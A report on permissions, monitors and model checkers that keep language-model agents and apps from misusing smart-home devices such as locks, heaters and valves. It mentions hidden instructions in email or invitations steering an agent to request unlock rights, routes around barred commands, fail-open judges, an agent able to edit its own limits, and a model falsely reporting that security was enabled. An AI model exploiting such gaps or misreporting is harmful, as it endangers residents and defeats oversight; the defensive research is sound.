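| Lock the front door | Unattended | – | People inside can open it without a key | A mistake usually costs a walk to the door |
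| Unlock the front door | Confirmed | 30 seconds, then relocks | Approval on a phone the agent can't control | Someone may enter before anyone notices |
| Report whether the door is locked | Unattended | Residents only | Never in messages to other people | A burglar could use it |
| Turn the oven on | Confirmed | Up to 220 °C, with a set run time | The approver is home and has looked inside | Fire |
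| Turn the oven off | Unattended | – | The agent tells whoever is cooking | A mistake costs a meal |
| Turn a portable heater on | Confirmed | Up to 22 °C for 60 minutes | The approver is awake and in the room | Fire, or an overheated infant |
| Set the central heating | Unattended | 16 to 23 °C | Confirmation above 23 °C, barred below 16 °C | Small errors act slowly and people can feel them |
| Close the main water valve | Unattended | – | Only after a leak alarm, and barred if the pipe feeds sprinklers | Delay makes a flood worse |
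| Reopen the main water valve | Confirmed | – | Someone has checked the pipes | The flood could start again |
| Close the gas valve | Unattended | – | Only after a gas alarm, with an alert to everyone | A cold house is better than an explosion |
| Open the gas valve | Barred | – | A person does it at the valve | Gas could escape from an unlit burner |
| Disarm the burglar alarm | Confirmed | One entry, then rearms | Same approval as for the door | Nobody may notice that it is off |
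| Silence a smoke alarm | Barred | – | A person presses the button on the alarm | Sleeping people depend on it |

A prompt isn't enough for the oven because an owner at the office can't see what is inside it. Under the proposal, only someone who has looked inside can give approval.

Smart plugs have no row because their tier depends on what they power. An agent could safely turn off a lamp, but the same command could stop an oxygen machine. The owner should label each plug, and the agent should need confirmation to turn an unlabeled one on or off.

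Two rules can apply to the same command, such as closing the water valve after a leak alarm in a house with sprinklers. Yan also built a prototype that sorts tools by their consequences and applies the most restrictive rule when several match. That default is sensible here too, so the agent would leave the valve open and alert someone.

### Unlocking for paramedics

Suppose a man who lives alone falls and can't reach his phone. The agent hears him call for help and requests an ambulance. It needs his confirmation to unlock the door, but he is unconscious by the time the crew arrives.

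If the door unlocked whenever the owner didn't answer within two minutes, a burglar could get in by playing a recorded cry for help through an open window while the owner was asleep.

It would be safer to name other approvers in advance, such as a daughter or a monitoring service, who can speak to the ambulance crew before approving from their own phones. The agent can turn on the porch light and call each approver in turn. But it shouldn't read the keypad code to a caller, since that has the same effect as unlocking the door. If nobody answers, the crew may have to force the door, which takes time and damages it.

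Someone who has frequent seizures might reasonably accept the risk of a burglary and choose automatic unlocking, because the harm from not acting is much more likely for them.

### A leak while nobody is home

A burst pipe that releases 20 liters a minute puts 800 liters into the house during its owner's 40-minute meeting. Closing the valve at once would prevent most of that, but leak sensors also give false alarms.

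Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for approval during a real leak adds $5,000 of damage, closing the valve for a false alarm causes $20 of inconvenience, and only 1 alarm in 100 is real.

- Average cost of waiting: 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 per alarm.
- Average cost of closing at once: 0.99 × $20 = $19.80 per alarm.

Closing at once is cheaper even though 99 of the 100 closures are unnecessary, and it stays cheaper as long as at least about 1 alarm in 250 is real. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* likewise separates guarding a home from ordinary control, partly because the two differ in their tolerance for false alarms and missed events.

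In a house where the same pipe feeds sprinklers, the agent should instead call a neighbor who can look at the leak and knows where the shutoff is.

### Harmless commands that add up

*PAIR* (2026) surveyed 129 people about what they would want from a household robot that could also control smart devices. If the robot had to work every device by hand, 96 percent of the requests would need several skills. About 40 percent could be completed entirely through device commands, so an agent without a robot's body could handle them.

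A sequence can be dangerous even if every command in it belongs in the unattended tier. Suppose someone asks an agent to stop the drafts and keep the living room warm. The agent closes the motorized windows, turns off the extractor fan and sets the central heating to 23 °C. If an old gas heater without a flue is burning in the room, carbon monoxide can build up.

Repeating one small command can have a similar effect. An agent allowed to raise the temperature one degree at a time can raise it from 20 to 30 °C in ten steps. A limit on the final temperature prevents this, but a limit on the size of each change doesn't.

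There are too many combinations of device functions for surveys to rate. The 146 functions in the Tyche study make 10,585 pairs and 508,080 groups of three, and each user rated only half of the single functions. A more practical method is to list dangerous states, such as "fuel burning in a room without ventilation", and have the hub check whether each command would create one before running it.

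The hub can check only for devices it has a record of. The list won't help with a 30-year-old gas heater that has no network connection unless the owner has entered it manually. The room still needs a carbon monoxide alarm that works without the hub and that the agent can't silence.

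## Measurements of deployed apps: more device rights than they need

To let an agent lock the door but not unlock it, a household needs a platform that can grant the two rights separately. In 2015, Samsung's SmartThings couldn't do this for its apps, and more than half of the apps held rights they never used.

Researchers found this by comparing each app's rights with its code. Such a comparison can reveal rights that an app doesn't use, but not how often anyone has misused them.

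### Counting unused rights in 499 apps

In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined 499 of the 521 apps in the SmartThings store. They also collected 132 device handlers, the programs that connect particular kinds of device to the platform.

The official documentation listed only 66 of the 93 commands that apps could receive, so the team got the full list from the platform's own software. They then used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, to look for two kinds of overprivilege, meaning rights to device functions that an app doesn't need:

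- **Within a capability:** the app requested a capability but used only some of its commands and readings. This applied to 276 apps (55 percent).
- **Across capabilities:** the app received whole capabilities that it never used. This applied to 213 apps (43 percent).

Some apps may be in both groups, so the two figures can't be added. Both are probably too low, because the team gave apps the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and assumed each app was connected to the simplest compatible devices.

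The method also can't detect when an app uses a right it shouldn't. If a battery monitor secretly copied door codes, the method would count its right to read them as used.

### An app that locks the door at 11 p.m.

Suppose an app's only job is to lock the front door at 11 p.m. The developer requests the "lock" capability, and the owner selects the front door lock during installation. On SmartThings in 2015, the app would have received at least these rights:

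| Right | Needed? | Why the app has it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | Yes | It is part of the "lock" capability |
| Unlock the door | No | It is part of the same capability |
| Read whether the door is locked | No | It is part of the same capability |
| Set door codes | No | The lock supports a separate capability for codes |
| Read the battery level | No | The lock supports a separate capability for the battery |

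The right to unlock comes from a capability that covers too much. The app also gets the right to set door codes because SmartThings gave an app every capability of a device once the owner had selected it, including those the developer hadn't requested. The installation screen listed compatible devices but didn't tell the owner which rights the app would get.

Splitting "lock" into separate capabilities for locking and unlocking wouldn't have been enough, because the front door lock would have supported both and the app would still have received both. SmartThings would also have had to stop giving apps capabilities they hadn't requested.

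Developers often couldn't avoid the extra rights, and some relied on them. The team found 68 apps that used functions from capabilities they hadn't requested. One app played music when a door opened and also switched the speaker on, but its developer had requested only the music player capability. If the developer had also requested the "switch" capability, the owner would have seen two identical screens for choosing the speaker. Removing the extra rights would have broken such apps, and more apps would have been affected as the store grew.

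Fernandes and colleagues found that Apple's HomeKit gave an app access to every device in the home or to none. The AllJoyn framework allowed separate rules for each interface of a device, but users had to set them up themselves.

### What the demonstrations established

The team used a test home to see what these weaknesses made possible. They added a working code to a door lock through an app that was only supposed to lock and unlock it. An intruder with that code could still get in after the developer fixed the app. A battery-monitoring app written by the team could obtain new door codes as the owner created them.

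In another test, an app with no right to use the siren set it off through a second app that had that right. The team also turned off a vacation mode that made an empty house look occupied. All four attacks needed some help from the owner, such as installing an app or following a link.

The siren result matters for barred commands. Suppose an agent can't unlock the door but can change the house from "away" to "home", and an old automation unlocks the door whenever that happens. The agent can then unlock the door without sending an unlock command. Anyone who bars a command should also check which automations can send it.

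Owners were unlikely to notice the danger. The team described the battery monitor to 22 SmartThings users, over half of whom had more than six years of professional programming experience. Twenty wanted it to monitor the door lock, but only three thought it could send door codes to someone else. Six of the 22 reported that a faulty app or rule had caused a security-related incident in their home. This was a small sample of enthusiasts, so these shares may not hold for other owners.

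### What SmartThings changed

The researchers told SmartThings about the problems in December 2015. In April 2016, the company replied that a team was reviewing new and existing apps, and that it was continuing to limit access to what each action needed. The review was the immediate fix, so protection depended on reviewers spotting bad code.

Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) announced the removal of the old type of app, and SmartThings later gave December 31, 2022, as the shutdown date. The 55 percent figure therefore describes a platform that no longer exists.

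SmartThings now protects operations with "scopes", permissions that the user authorizes. Developers list the scopes when they register an app, according to SmartThings' *API Access App Setup*.

Scopes can still be broad. The sample request in SmartThings' *Implement the OAuth 2.0 Flow* includes scopes for reading and controlling devices, with an asterisk instead of a specific device. A forum reply in *Has something changed concerning smartapp and permissions* explains that such scopes cover every device in the location, and that without them an app can reach only the devices the user selected. A developer who copies the sample request to build a lamp app would also request control of the front door lock.

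Choosing individual devices avoids that problem, but the 11 p.m. app could apparently still unlock the door, because the scopes in the sample separate reading from control but don't separate locking from unlocking.

### Asking at the moment of use

Tyche, which groups device functions by risk, fixes permissions at installation. *ContexIoT*, by Jia, Chen and colleagues, instead prompts the user for approval when an app first tries a sensitive action in a new context. The context includes the event that triggered the action, the path through the app's code and the source of the data.

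In one ContexIoT example, an app locks the door a few minutes after someone closes it, but also contains a hidden function that unlocks the door on a command from the internet. The user approves the locking once. When the hidden function runs, ContexIoT detects a different context and prompts the user for approval again.

The team tested ContexIoT on 25 apps they built to represent different attacks. They ran 22 and checked the code of the other three by hand, and ContexIoT distinguished the attack from normal behavior in all 25. They also ran 283 ordinary SmartThings apps, triggering as many functions as they could. These apps averaged only 3.5 prompts each over their lifetimes, because ContexIoT remembers earlier answers.

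ContexIoT caused little delay. It added an average of 67 milliseconds on simulated devices and about 10 percent to the time needed to lock a real door.

The perfect score means that ContexIoT would have prompted users about every attack. No users answered prompts in these tests, so the score doesn't show whether people would have refused.

ContexIoT also keeps the number of prompts low partly by ignoring differences in value. For example, it treats battery reports of 99 and 95 percent as the same context. That is sensible for batteries, but if a designer applied the same rule to a heater, a user who approved 20 °C could also be approving 35 °C.

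### Comparing the description with the code

*SmartAuth*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, checks whether an app does what its description says. It extracts the devices and actions from the description and compares them with those in the code. If the description says the app starts the coffee machine while someone showers, but the code also unlocks the door, SmartAuth warns the user about the lock.

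Tian and colleagues manually checked the rules SmartAuth extracted and found no false negatives and 3.9 percent false positives. They also tested it on users, which is valuable because permission systems are usually not tested this way. In a laboratory study, 100 people chose between similar apps in five pairs, and one app in each pair had unexpected rights. They report that people using SmartAuth were significantly more likely to avoid the app with those rights.

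Analyzing an app took about 10 seconds and had to happen only once. Blocking all remote access, the most extreme setting, caused up to 3.3 percent of apps to lose some function.

A dishonest developer could get around the comparison by writing a vague description, such as "Manages your home's security", which could cover unlocking the door at any hour.

### Tracking where data goes

An app can do harm using only the rights it needs. An app that recognizes faces and unlocks the door needs the camera, and it needs the internet to notify the owner. Together, those rights also let it upload pictures of everyone who visits.

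*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) requires developers to declare where each kind of data may go. The face recognition app can send camera data to the lock and the door's status to the internet, but not camera data to the internet. Code that handles the pictures runs in an isolated area, and FlowFence labels its output, so the restriction still applies after the app has processed the data.

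The team converted three apps, which controlled lights, recognized faces at a door and measured heart rate. FlowFence enforced the declared flows in all three. Recognizing a face and unlocking the door took 4.9 percent longer. Turning on the lights took almost 70 percent longer, but few people would notice the increase from 160 to 270 milliseconds.

The larger burden is developers' time. One developer spent five days converting the three apps, which grew from 232 to 332 lines of code on average. ContexIoT, by contrast, modifies existing apps automatically.

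FlowFence protects information better than it protects a door that unlocks by face recognition. If a burglar fools the recognition software with a photograph, the door opens even though the data goes exactly where the developer said it would.

### Declared and actual behavior in newer apps

Developers' declarations about their apps can be unreliable. Help Net Security's *Apple privacy labels often don’t match what Chinese smart home apps do* describes a comparison of 49 apps' App Store privacy labels with their privacy policies and behavior. Twenty-three apps were labeled as collecting no data linked to the user, even though they required a phone number to register. Six were labeled as collecting no data at all, but their policies described collecting data and sharing it with other companies' software.

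The comparison concerns data collection, so it doesn't show how many of these apps have unnecessary rights over locks or heaters. But it is a good reason for platforms to check what developers declare instead of just showing it to users.

By default, Home Assistant and Google give agents far more access through MCP than most requests need. Dimming a bedroom lamp, for example, requires only one command on one device.

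### Why an agent's needs are harder to measure

The code of the 11 p.m. app contains a lock command but no unlock command, so an analyst can see that the app doesn't need the right to unlock. An agent's code usually doesn't contain specific device commands. It passes on whatever command the language model generates, which depends on the user's future requests.

The SmartThings study included 26 apps that chose the name of a command while running, and in 20 of them the name could come from outside the app. The automatic analysis couldn't handle these apps, so the researchers read them by hand and found only two with unnecessary rights. This low count is hardly reassuring, because an app that runs any command it receives can use every right it has.

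In 2016, SmartThings promised to check that apps didn't run commands whose names they received over the web. Agents that connect to home platforms are designed to do something similar.

The three newer permission systems also depend on features that agents lack. ContexIoT needs few prompts because an ordinary app has a limited number of paths through its code. An agent might send every command along the same path, from the model to a tool, whether the command originated with the user or with a malicious calendar invitation. To distinguish these cases, ContexIoT would have to record which text influenced the model, and it might then have to prompt the user about almost every new request.

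SmartAuth would have little to compare, because a description like "helps around the house" fits any command. FlowFence's labels would spread too widely, because once the model has seen camera footage, anything it writes could contain information from that footage. A strict system would stop the agent from sending even a shopping list, while a looser one could let it send a description of who is at home.

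An owner could instead compare an agent's rights with the commands it has sent over a month. That would identify a heater the agent never uses, but it would also flag for removal the right to close the water valve, which the agent may need only once in ten years.

### Rights for one task

Designers don't have to predict everything an agent will ever need if they grant rights for one task at a time. Suppose a user says at 10 p.m., "Lock the front door at 11 and turn off the downstairs lights." The home platform could handle the request like this:

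1. It grants the agent "lock" for the front door and "off" for the downstairs lights.
2. The rights become active at 11:00.
3. The agent sends the commands.
4. The platform withdraws the rights when the task is finished, or at 11:10 at the latest.

The agent would have rights over the door for at most 10 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 0.7 percent. If hidden instructions reached it at 3 a.m., it would have no permission to operate the lock. HearthNet's expiring authorizations work similarly.

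Expiry alone offers little protection during those 10 minutes, because unlocking a door takes only a second. The grant also has to be narrow, and many platforms can't make it narrow enough. Matter's Operate privilege, for example, covers both locking and unlocking, so the platform would have to filter the commands itself.

Someone or something also has to decide which rights the task requires. If the agent's model does this after reading the user's email, hidden text in a message could cause it to request the right to unlock. A separate program could set the rights from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything else, but it might misinterpret the request. Asking the user to approve each grant would catch some of those mistakes but add another prompt.

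This method works poorly for standing goals. "Keep the house comfortable" has no end point, so the rights would either last indefinitely or need regular renewal. The platform could grant a permanent right to set the heating between 16 and 23 °C and require a new grant for anything else.

A right to turn something off may also need to last longer than the right to turn it on. If an agent starts the oven at 6:00 and all its rights expire at 6:10, it can't turn the oven off at 6:40. The platform should let the agent keep the right to turn the oven off until the oven is off, and the start command should include a 40-minute limit in case the agent crashes.

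## Prototype systems that check home automation rules before and while they run

Two automation rules can together leave a house's windows open at night, even if each rule has only the permissions it needs. Suppose one rule opens the living room windows when the room reaches 26 °C, and another turns on the heater at dusk. Each is harmless by itself, but on some evenings the heater will warm the room to 26 °C a few hours after dark, and the windows will open while the family is asleep.

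Researchers have built prototypes that check for such combinations before or while the rules run. Their tests show what each prototype catches, but not how common such problems are in real homes.

### Searching for a forbidden state

A safety property rules out a particular situation, such as an unlocked door when nobody is home. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this property is:

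G ¬(nobody home ∧ door unlocked)

G means "in every state from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A program called a model checker tests the property on a simplified model of the home. *IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two SmartThings apps and an owner called Alice. Auto Mode Change switches the home to "away" when Alice leaves. Unlock Door, according to its description, unlocks the door when she asks it to.

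Alice, the mode and the door can each be in one of two states here, which makes eight combinations. The checker starts from an ordinary one, tries each possible event and follows the apps' reactions:

| Step | Alice | Mode | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Home | Home | Locked |
| Alice leaves | Away | Home | Locked |
| Auto Mode Change reacts | Away | Away | Locked |
| Unlock Door reacts | Away | Away | Unlocked |

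The last row violates the property, so the checker stops and outputs the sequence, called a counterexample. The sequence shows that Unlock Door also unlocks the door whenever the mode changes, which is missing from its description. If the checker had explored every reachable state without finding a violation, the property would hold for this model.

Real homes have far more states. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels already have 4,500 combinations. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) reduces the number by keeping only the values that matter to an app's code. If an app only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F (20°C), the model needs just two settings, 68°F and "anything else".

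### Three checks before running and one during

Soteria and IoTSan check apps before they run. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) also works in advance, but it writes or repairs the rules itself. *IoTGuard* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) checks each command while the apps are running. It also covers rules from IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects devices and online accounts.

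| System | Input | Tested on | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | App code, 35 properties | 65 apps | 9 apps violated properties alone, and 3 groups did together | About 17 seconds to model an app with 180 states |
| IoTSan | App code, users' settings, 45 properties | 150 apps in 76 configurations | 147 violations | From 1 second to 23 hours |
| AutoTap | Properties chosen from menus, any existing rules | 158 sets of properties, 25 faulty sets of rules | Rules for 157 sets, repairs for 23 | – |
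| IoTGuard | Modified apps, a list of policies | 35 apps and 30 IFTTT rules | Violations of 11 policies | About 90 milliseconds added per action, or 122 with ten interacting apps |

The first three add no delay to a command, because they finish before the rules run.

In the Soteria tests, nine apps violated a property when checked individually, and all nine came from a community forum. None of the 35 apps that SmartThings had reviewed did. The researchers confirmed the violations by hand, but some users wanted the flagged behavior. One used a flood sensor to tell him when there was no water, so he could water his trees at Christmas. Another pointed out that lights turning on and off in an empty house can make it look occupied.

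IoTSan also catches mistakes in how people set up an app. Seven student volunteers configured an app that controls either a heater or an air conditioner, and five connected both, so the app would have run them at the same time. The volunteers' configurations accounted for 97 of the 147 violations and the researchers' own for 38. The other 12 came from simulated failures, such as a broken motion sensor that left the door unlocked after everyone had gone out. None of the apps checked whether a device had carried out a command.

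AutoTap addresses a different mistake, forgetting a case. A rule that closes the window when it starts to rain does nothing if someone opens the window during the rain. The user tells AutoTap that the window should never be open while it is raining, and AutoTap generates a rule for each case. It does this by finding every step in its model that leads from an allowed state to a forbidden one and adding or changing a rule there.

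In a test with 78 people, one task was to keep a robot vacuum from getting stuck on the curtain cord when the curtains were open. Fewer than 5 percent of the people writing rules came up with both that they needed, while over 55 percent of those using AutoTap stated the property correctly.

AutoTap's approach suits windows better than locks because its new rules can react after the forbidden state has begun. Zhang and colleagues accept these brief violations. A window that closes a few seconds after opening lets in little rain, but someone could walk through a door before it relocks.

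### Half of IFTTT rules flagged

Home automation rules can also let strangers trigger actions or see private information. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 different IFTTT rules, then called recipes. They labeled each trigger by who could cause it or know about it, and each action by who could see its result or should be able to control it.

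If a rule changes a phone's wallpaper whenever someone posts a photo to an online forum, strangers can control the wallpaper. The researchers call this an integrity violation. In a secrecy violation, a rule moves private information somewhere more public, for example by posting on social media when the owner leaves home. Of the rules, 49.9 percent had at least one of these violations.

This figure is a poor measure of how many rules are dangerous, since it includes nuisances as minor as an unwanted wallpaper. A 2020 follow-up, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. The automated method flagged about 57 percent of them, but significantly fewer posed a realistic risk once the researchers considered how people used them. For instance, a rule that logs door openings to a spreadsheet is much less risky if only the owner can open the spreadsheet.

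### A monitor, step by step

A monitor in the home's hub could handle the window and heater example like this:

1. At 9:30 p.m. the room reaches 26 °C and the window rule sends "open". The monitor intercepts the command.
2. It predicts the next state by copying the current one (dark outside, nobody downstairs, windows closed) and changing "closed" to "open".
3. It compares the predicted state with its policies. One of them is "never (dark and downstairs windows open and nobody downstairs)", so the command would violate it.
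4. It blocks the command or asks a resident. If no policy had matched, it would have passed the command on to the windows.

Blocking the command keeps burglars out, but the heater stays on and the room keeps getting warmer, so the monitor should also turn the heater off. The monitor would have had to predict the room's temperature several hours ahead to catch the problem at dusk, when the heater came on and the windows were closed.

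IoTGuard uses a simpler form of prediction. It modifies each app to request approval from a server before acting. The server keeps a graph of events and the actions they cause, and checks whether the new action would complete a forbidden chain, such as the door unlocking because the owner left. If so, it can reject the action or ask the user. Celik and colleagues consider asking less secure because some users won't understand the warning, and waiting for an answer can also delay an automation while everyone is asleep.

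In the first test, IoTGuard caught all 12 violations in 20 flawed apps and rules that the team wrote. The second test used published apps and rules in a simulated home with 29 devices. The paper gives the number of blocked actions as both 16 and 18, apparently because one entry covers a heater, a coffee machine and a slow cooker. Several blocked actions were harmless, such as turning on a light that was already on, but others mattered more, such as switching off an alarm when the home changed to "away" or "sleeping".

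The added delay is small, since real devices often take more than a second to respond.

A monitor suits an AI agent better than an advance check does. IoTSan can't analyze apps that find and choose devices while running, as many agents do, whereas a monitor needs only the command itself. But IoTGuard puts its check in the app's code, and an agent's code contains no fixed list of commands. The check would have to be in the hub or in the tools the agent calls, as it is in some of the systems that researchers have since built to screen commands from language-model agents.

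### Heat and movement as hidden links

The heater rule and the window rule share no device and exchange no messages; they are connected only through the air in the room. Soteria links two apps when they share a device or when one app's action is an event that the other responds to, so it would miss this connection. *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022) lists Soteria as a tool that doesn't analyze the physical environment and IoTMon as one that does.

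IoTSan doesn't model how a heater warms a room either, but it tries every kind of sensor event in every order, including a hot room after dark, so it could find that the windows might open at night. The counterexample wouldn't show that the heater was the cause, though, and IoTSan would give the same warning for a house whose heater is too weak to warm the room to 26 °C.

Movement can link rules too. *SHACR* (2026) describes an apartment entrance with three rules that each look harmless alone. The first rule's action sets off the motion sensor. The second rule treats the motion as a sign that someone is present, and the third then unlocks the front door because it is daytime.

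A system can also learn these links from the home itself. IoTSafe, by Ding, Hu and Cheng, captures real physical interactions between devices and uses them to enforce policies at runtime. This could distinguish a weak heater from a strong one, but a link that appears only in winter would be hard to learn in summer.

### A language model as the resident

*From Ideal to Real* used fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. The inputs came from a language model playing a resident. Every 30 simulated minutes, the model received the time, the temperature and humidity, and the state of seven devices in a single room. It then chose which devices to turn on or off. A checker tested ten policies every simulated minute, using real outdoor weather from 2018 to 2023.

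Without a language model, the home violated four of the ten policies. With one, violations became more likely for every policy. The three policies violated most often required a suitable temperature, a suitable humidity and closed windows when nobody was home.

The researchers attribute the increase to the unpredictability of human behavior, but they didn't compare the model's choices with those of real residents. They also used small models from 2023, and at least one of the sample answers they gave the models as a guide contradicted itself, putting the room at 0 °C in the line about the heater and at 16 °C in the line about the air conditioner. Some of the violations may therefore come from a model's poor reasoning rather than from anything a person would do.

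The experiment is arguably better evidence about agents than about residents, because it put a language model in charge of the devices. It suggests that rules that work well on their own may not keep a home within its policies once a weak model can override them. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

### What a proof covers

If a model checker completes its search and finds no violation, it proves that no sequence of events in the model leads to a forbidden state. Whether this is also true of the real house depends on how accurately the model describes it. AutoTap, for example, assumes that every action succeeds immediately, so its guarantee doesn't cover a bolt that jams halfway.

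IoTSan can find mistakes, but it can't prove there are none, even within its model. It limits the number of events in a sequence and uses a memory-saving method that can miss some states. Checking longer sequences quickly becomes impractical. On a laptop, a system with five apps and ten devices took about 7 seconds to check with six events, 5.9 hours with ten and 23.4 hours with eleven.

Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Knox* that checking several properties across several routines is NP-hard. This means no known method is fast for every large case, so faster computers won't fully solve the problem. The paper reports that its algorithms greatly reduce checking time and still catch violations with high accuracy. It also calls Knox the first system to enable safety checking in such spaces, although Soteria and IoTSan checked safety properties in 2018.

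A proof also depends on someone having written the right policy. Soteria and IoTSan use lists of policies that their own researchers wrote, and Nguyen and colleagues expect safety regulations to supply more complete ones. For AutoTap, 71 owners of connected devices described what they wanted, and nearly all of these wishes fitted one of seven templates, such as "this event should never happen while that state is true".

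Users still make mistakes with templates. In the vacuum task, a common error was to say that open curtains and a running vacuum should always occur together. AutoTap would have followed this instruction by starting the vacuum whenever the curtains opened.

Experts make such mistakes too. *From Ideal to Real* describes one policy as keeping the heater off when the room is too warm and nobody is home, but the policy's formula turns the heater off if either condition is true. A monitor enforcing that formula would switch off the heating that keeps the pipes from freezing in an empty house in January.

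An agent could translate the owner's wishes into policies and describe a situation that each policy would block. But the owner should approve every change, because an agent that can edit the policies can remove its own limits.

### When blocking is unsafe

IoTGuard has a policy that the water valve must be closed when a sensor detects a leak. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robots and connected devices, includes tasks in which the leak sensor is wet because of a spill or a fault, and closing the valve, as the policy requires, fails the task.

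If the valve also feeds fire sprinklers, the leak policy conflicts with one that keeps the water on during a fire, and a monitor can't satisfy both. IoTGuard requires the user to choose between them in advance. If the user hasn't, it either applies the first matching policy or prompts the user, who is unlikely to respond while escaping a fire.

A policy that keeps the door locked while the owner is on vacation would also keep out a security guard the owner had arranged to let in. IoTSan classifies turning off the heater in a cold room as unsafe. A monitor that enforced this rule would stop an agent from turning off the heater even if it smelled of burning, though anyone in the room could still unplug it.

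*Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) finds a similar gap in access control research. It criticizes earlier surveys for not treating the physical consequences of enforcement as a separate problem.

The monitor can fail. In IoTGuard's published code, an app acts only if the server's reply approves the action, so a crashed server would apparently block every action, including turning off a heater. A safer design would set a default for each command. If the monitor didn't reply, the hub could still turn off a portable heater but refuse to unlock the door.

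Policies should also include a safe response to each forbidden state. For the windows, the response could be to keep them closed, turn off the heater and tell someone. If the monitor can't reach the heater, the heater's own thermal cut-out still protects against a fire.

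## Tests of language-model agents and the checks placed around them

A monitor in the hub evaluates a command only after an agent has chosen it, so the monitor's workload depends on how often agents choose badly. Researchers measure this by giving agents a list of tasks and counting the mistakes. They can use these tests to compare models and checks on the same tasks. But the error rates depend on how many traps the researchers included, so they don't show how often an agent would make mistakes in ordinary home use.

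### Wrong commands and dangerous ones

*SMH-Bench* contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. To pass a control task, an agent has to produce the right result and leave unrelated devices alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 13 models, at 85.2 percent. It completed 94 percent of simple commands but only 64 percent of requests to schedule an action or set up a standing rule. GPT-5.4 completed 94 and 49 percent, respectively. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so today's rates are probably higher. The gap between the two kinds of request is still a concern, because a badly scheduled command may run when nobody is watching.

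Agents do worse when something in the home has failed. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* tested six models on power cuts, conflicting sensor readings, life-threatening events and similar problems. The score fell for both missing and extra commands. No model scored above 49 percent on the 25 failure cases, although the best reached almost 90 percent on ordinary requests involving several devices.

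Most of the mistakes counted in these scores would be harmless, such as dimming the wrong lamp. The scores also leave out commands that an agent carries out correctly but should have refused. In *SafeToolBench* (2025), which covers such commands, agents made more errors in the home than in any other domain, including banking and medicine. One likely reason is that they often failed to notice an abnormal temperature or volume.

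Models detect danger better when the user names it. In *Speaking to the Edge*, a University of Sheffield doctoral thesis, Hewitt (2026) gave three small models the commands "flood my house" and "set my house on fire". All three refused both. But when a user asked one of the models to guard the home, it returned settings with the front door locked and the garage door unlocked, along with a message that it had enabled security measures.

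*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that controlled a robot arm. The agents refused 41 percent of tasks that would bring something hot into contact with a living victim, but only 7 percent of poisoning tasks, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They caused harm in 61 percent of the poisoning tasks, and this harm is of the same kind as METI's "indirect damage" from appliances.

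### Rules in the model's instructions

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) measured how much adding safety guidelines to a model's instructions helps in 150 simulated household tasks, such as making toast and then switching the toaster off. The researchers ran the agents with and without the guidelines, and also tested adding a second model that criticized each attempt before the agent tried again. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents handled safely.

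| Agent and task set | Neither | Guidelines only | Second model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, 100 tasks | 25 | 30 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, 50 tasks | 28 | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| Qwen3-32B, 100 tasks | 24 | 26 | 28 | 31 |
| Qwen3-32B, 50 tasks | 24 | 42 | 24 | 56 |

The guidelines helped in every row, by 2 to 32 percentage points, so a developer can't assume that a rule that works with one model and set of tasks will work with another. Both models are now out of date, and current ones would surely score higher.

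*Look Before You Jump In*, a more recent paper, supports the same conclusion. Its agents caused harm in 37.4 percent of episodes, and in 30.4 percent when the instructions included a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings. Telling the agents to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

One line in a prompt told the model to return an empty answer if no device was relevant. When Hewitt removed that line, Gemma 3, a small model from Google, began to operate devices unrelated to the request in the smallest home, so its accuracy there fell to 21 percent. It had scored between 87 and 99 percent with other prompts that included such a line.

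### A second model as judge

A second model can review a proposed command without having worked on the task itself. The results of Sadhu and colleagues look encouraging, but part of the gain came from the extra attempt. GPT-4.1 mini improved about half as much when it criticized its own work and tried again as it did with the second model.

The second model also criticized the agent's work at the end of an attempt. The agent can then start over in a simulator, but in a real kitchen the toaster would already have been on for some time. A judge for connected devices therefore has to approve or reject each command before the device receives it.

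In *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, Lin and Milani Fard (2025) tested an evaluator that judges actions in advance, using 162 records of agents' behavior that weren't specific to homes. GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. Adding a written description of the risk raised its accuracy to 75 percent, and GPT-4 with the same description reached 78 percent. Both models are long superseded, but the description helped far more than the better model did. An evaluator for a home would probably benefit from similar notes, such as "the baby sleeps in the back bedroom".

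Developers also have to decide what happens when the judge gives no usable answer. *CARE* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer commands, compares its own method with two simpler judges, a model with a general safety instruction and one with a list of threats. With both of these judges, the software allows a command if it can't read the answer. That default would be dangerous for a front door, because if the judge crashed, the software would approve every request to unlock it.

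Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, argue that fixed rules are too rigid for agents and that a separate reasoning engine should weigh the context. In their main example, a manager receives a detailed financial report and a junior analyst receives a summary. They present no measurements. Partial access of this kind suits information better than locks, which can only be locked or unlocked. They also argue that the model doing the task shouldn't control its own permissions.

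### A fixed checker after the model

Hewitt put an ordinary program, called a gatekeeper, between the model and the devices. It compares each command with a file that lists every device in the home, its settings and the allowed values for each setting. For example, a lamp's brightness can be any whole number from 0 to 100, and a window can be "open" or "closed". The gatekeeper blocks any command the file doesn't allow. It doesn't learn, so the same command always gets the same result.

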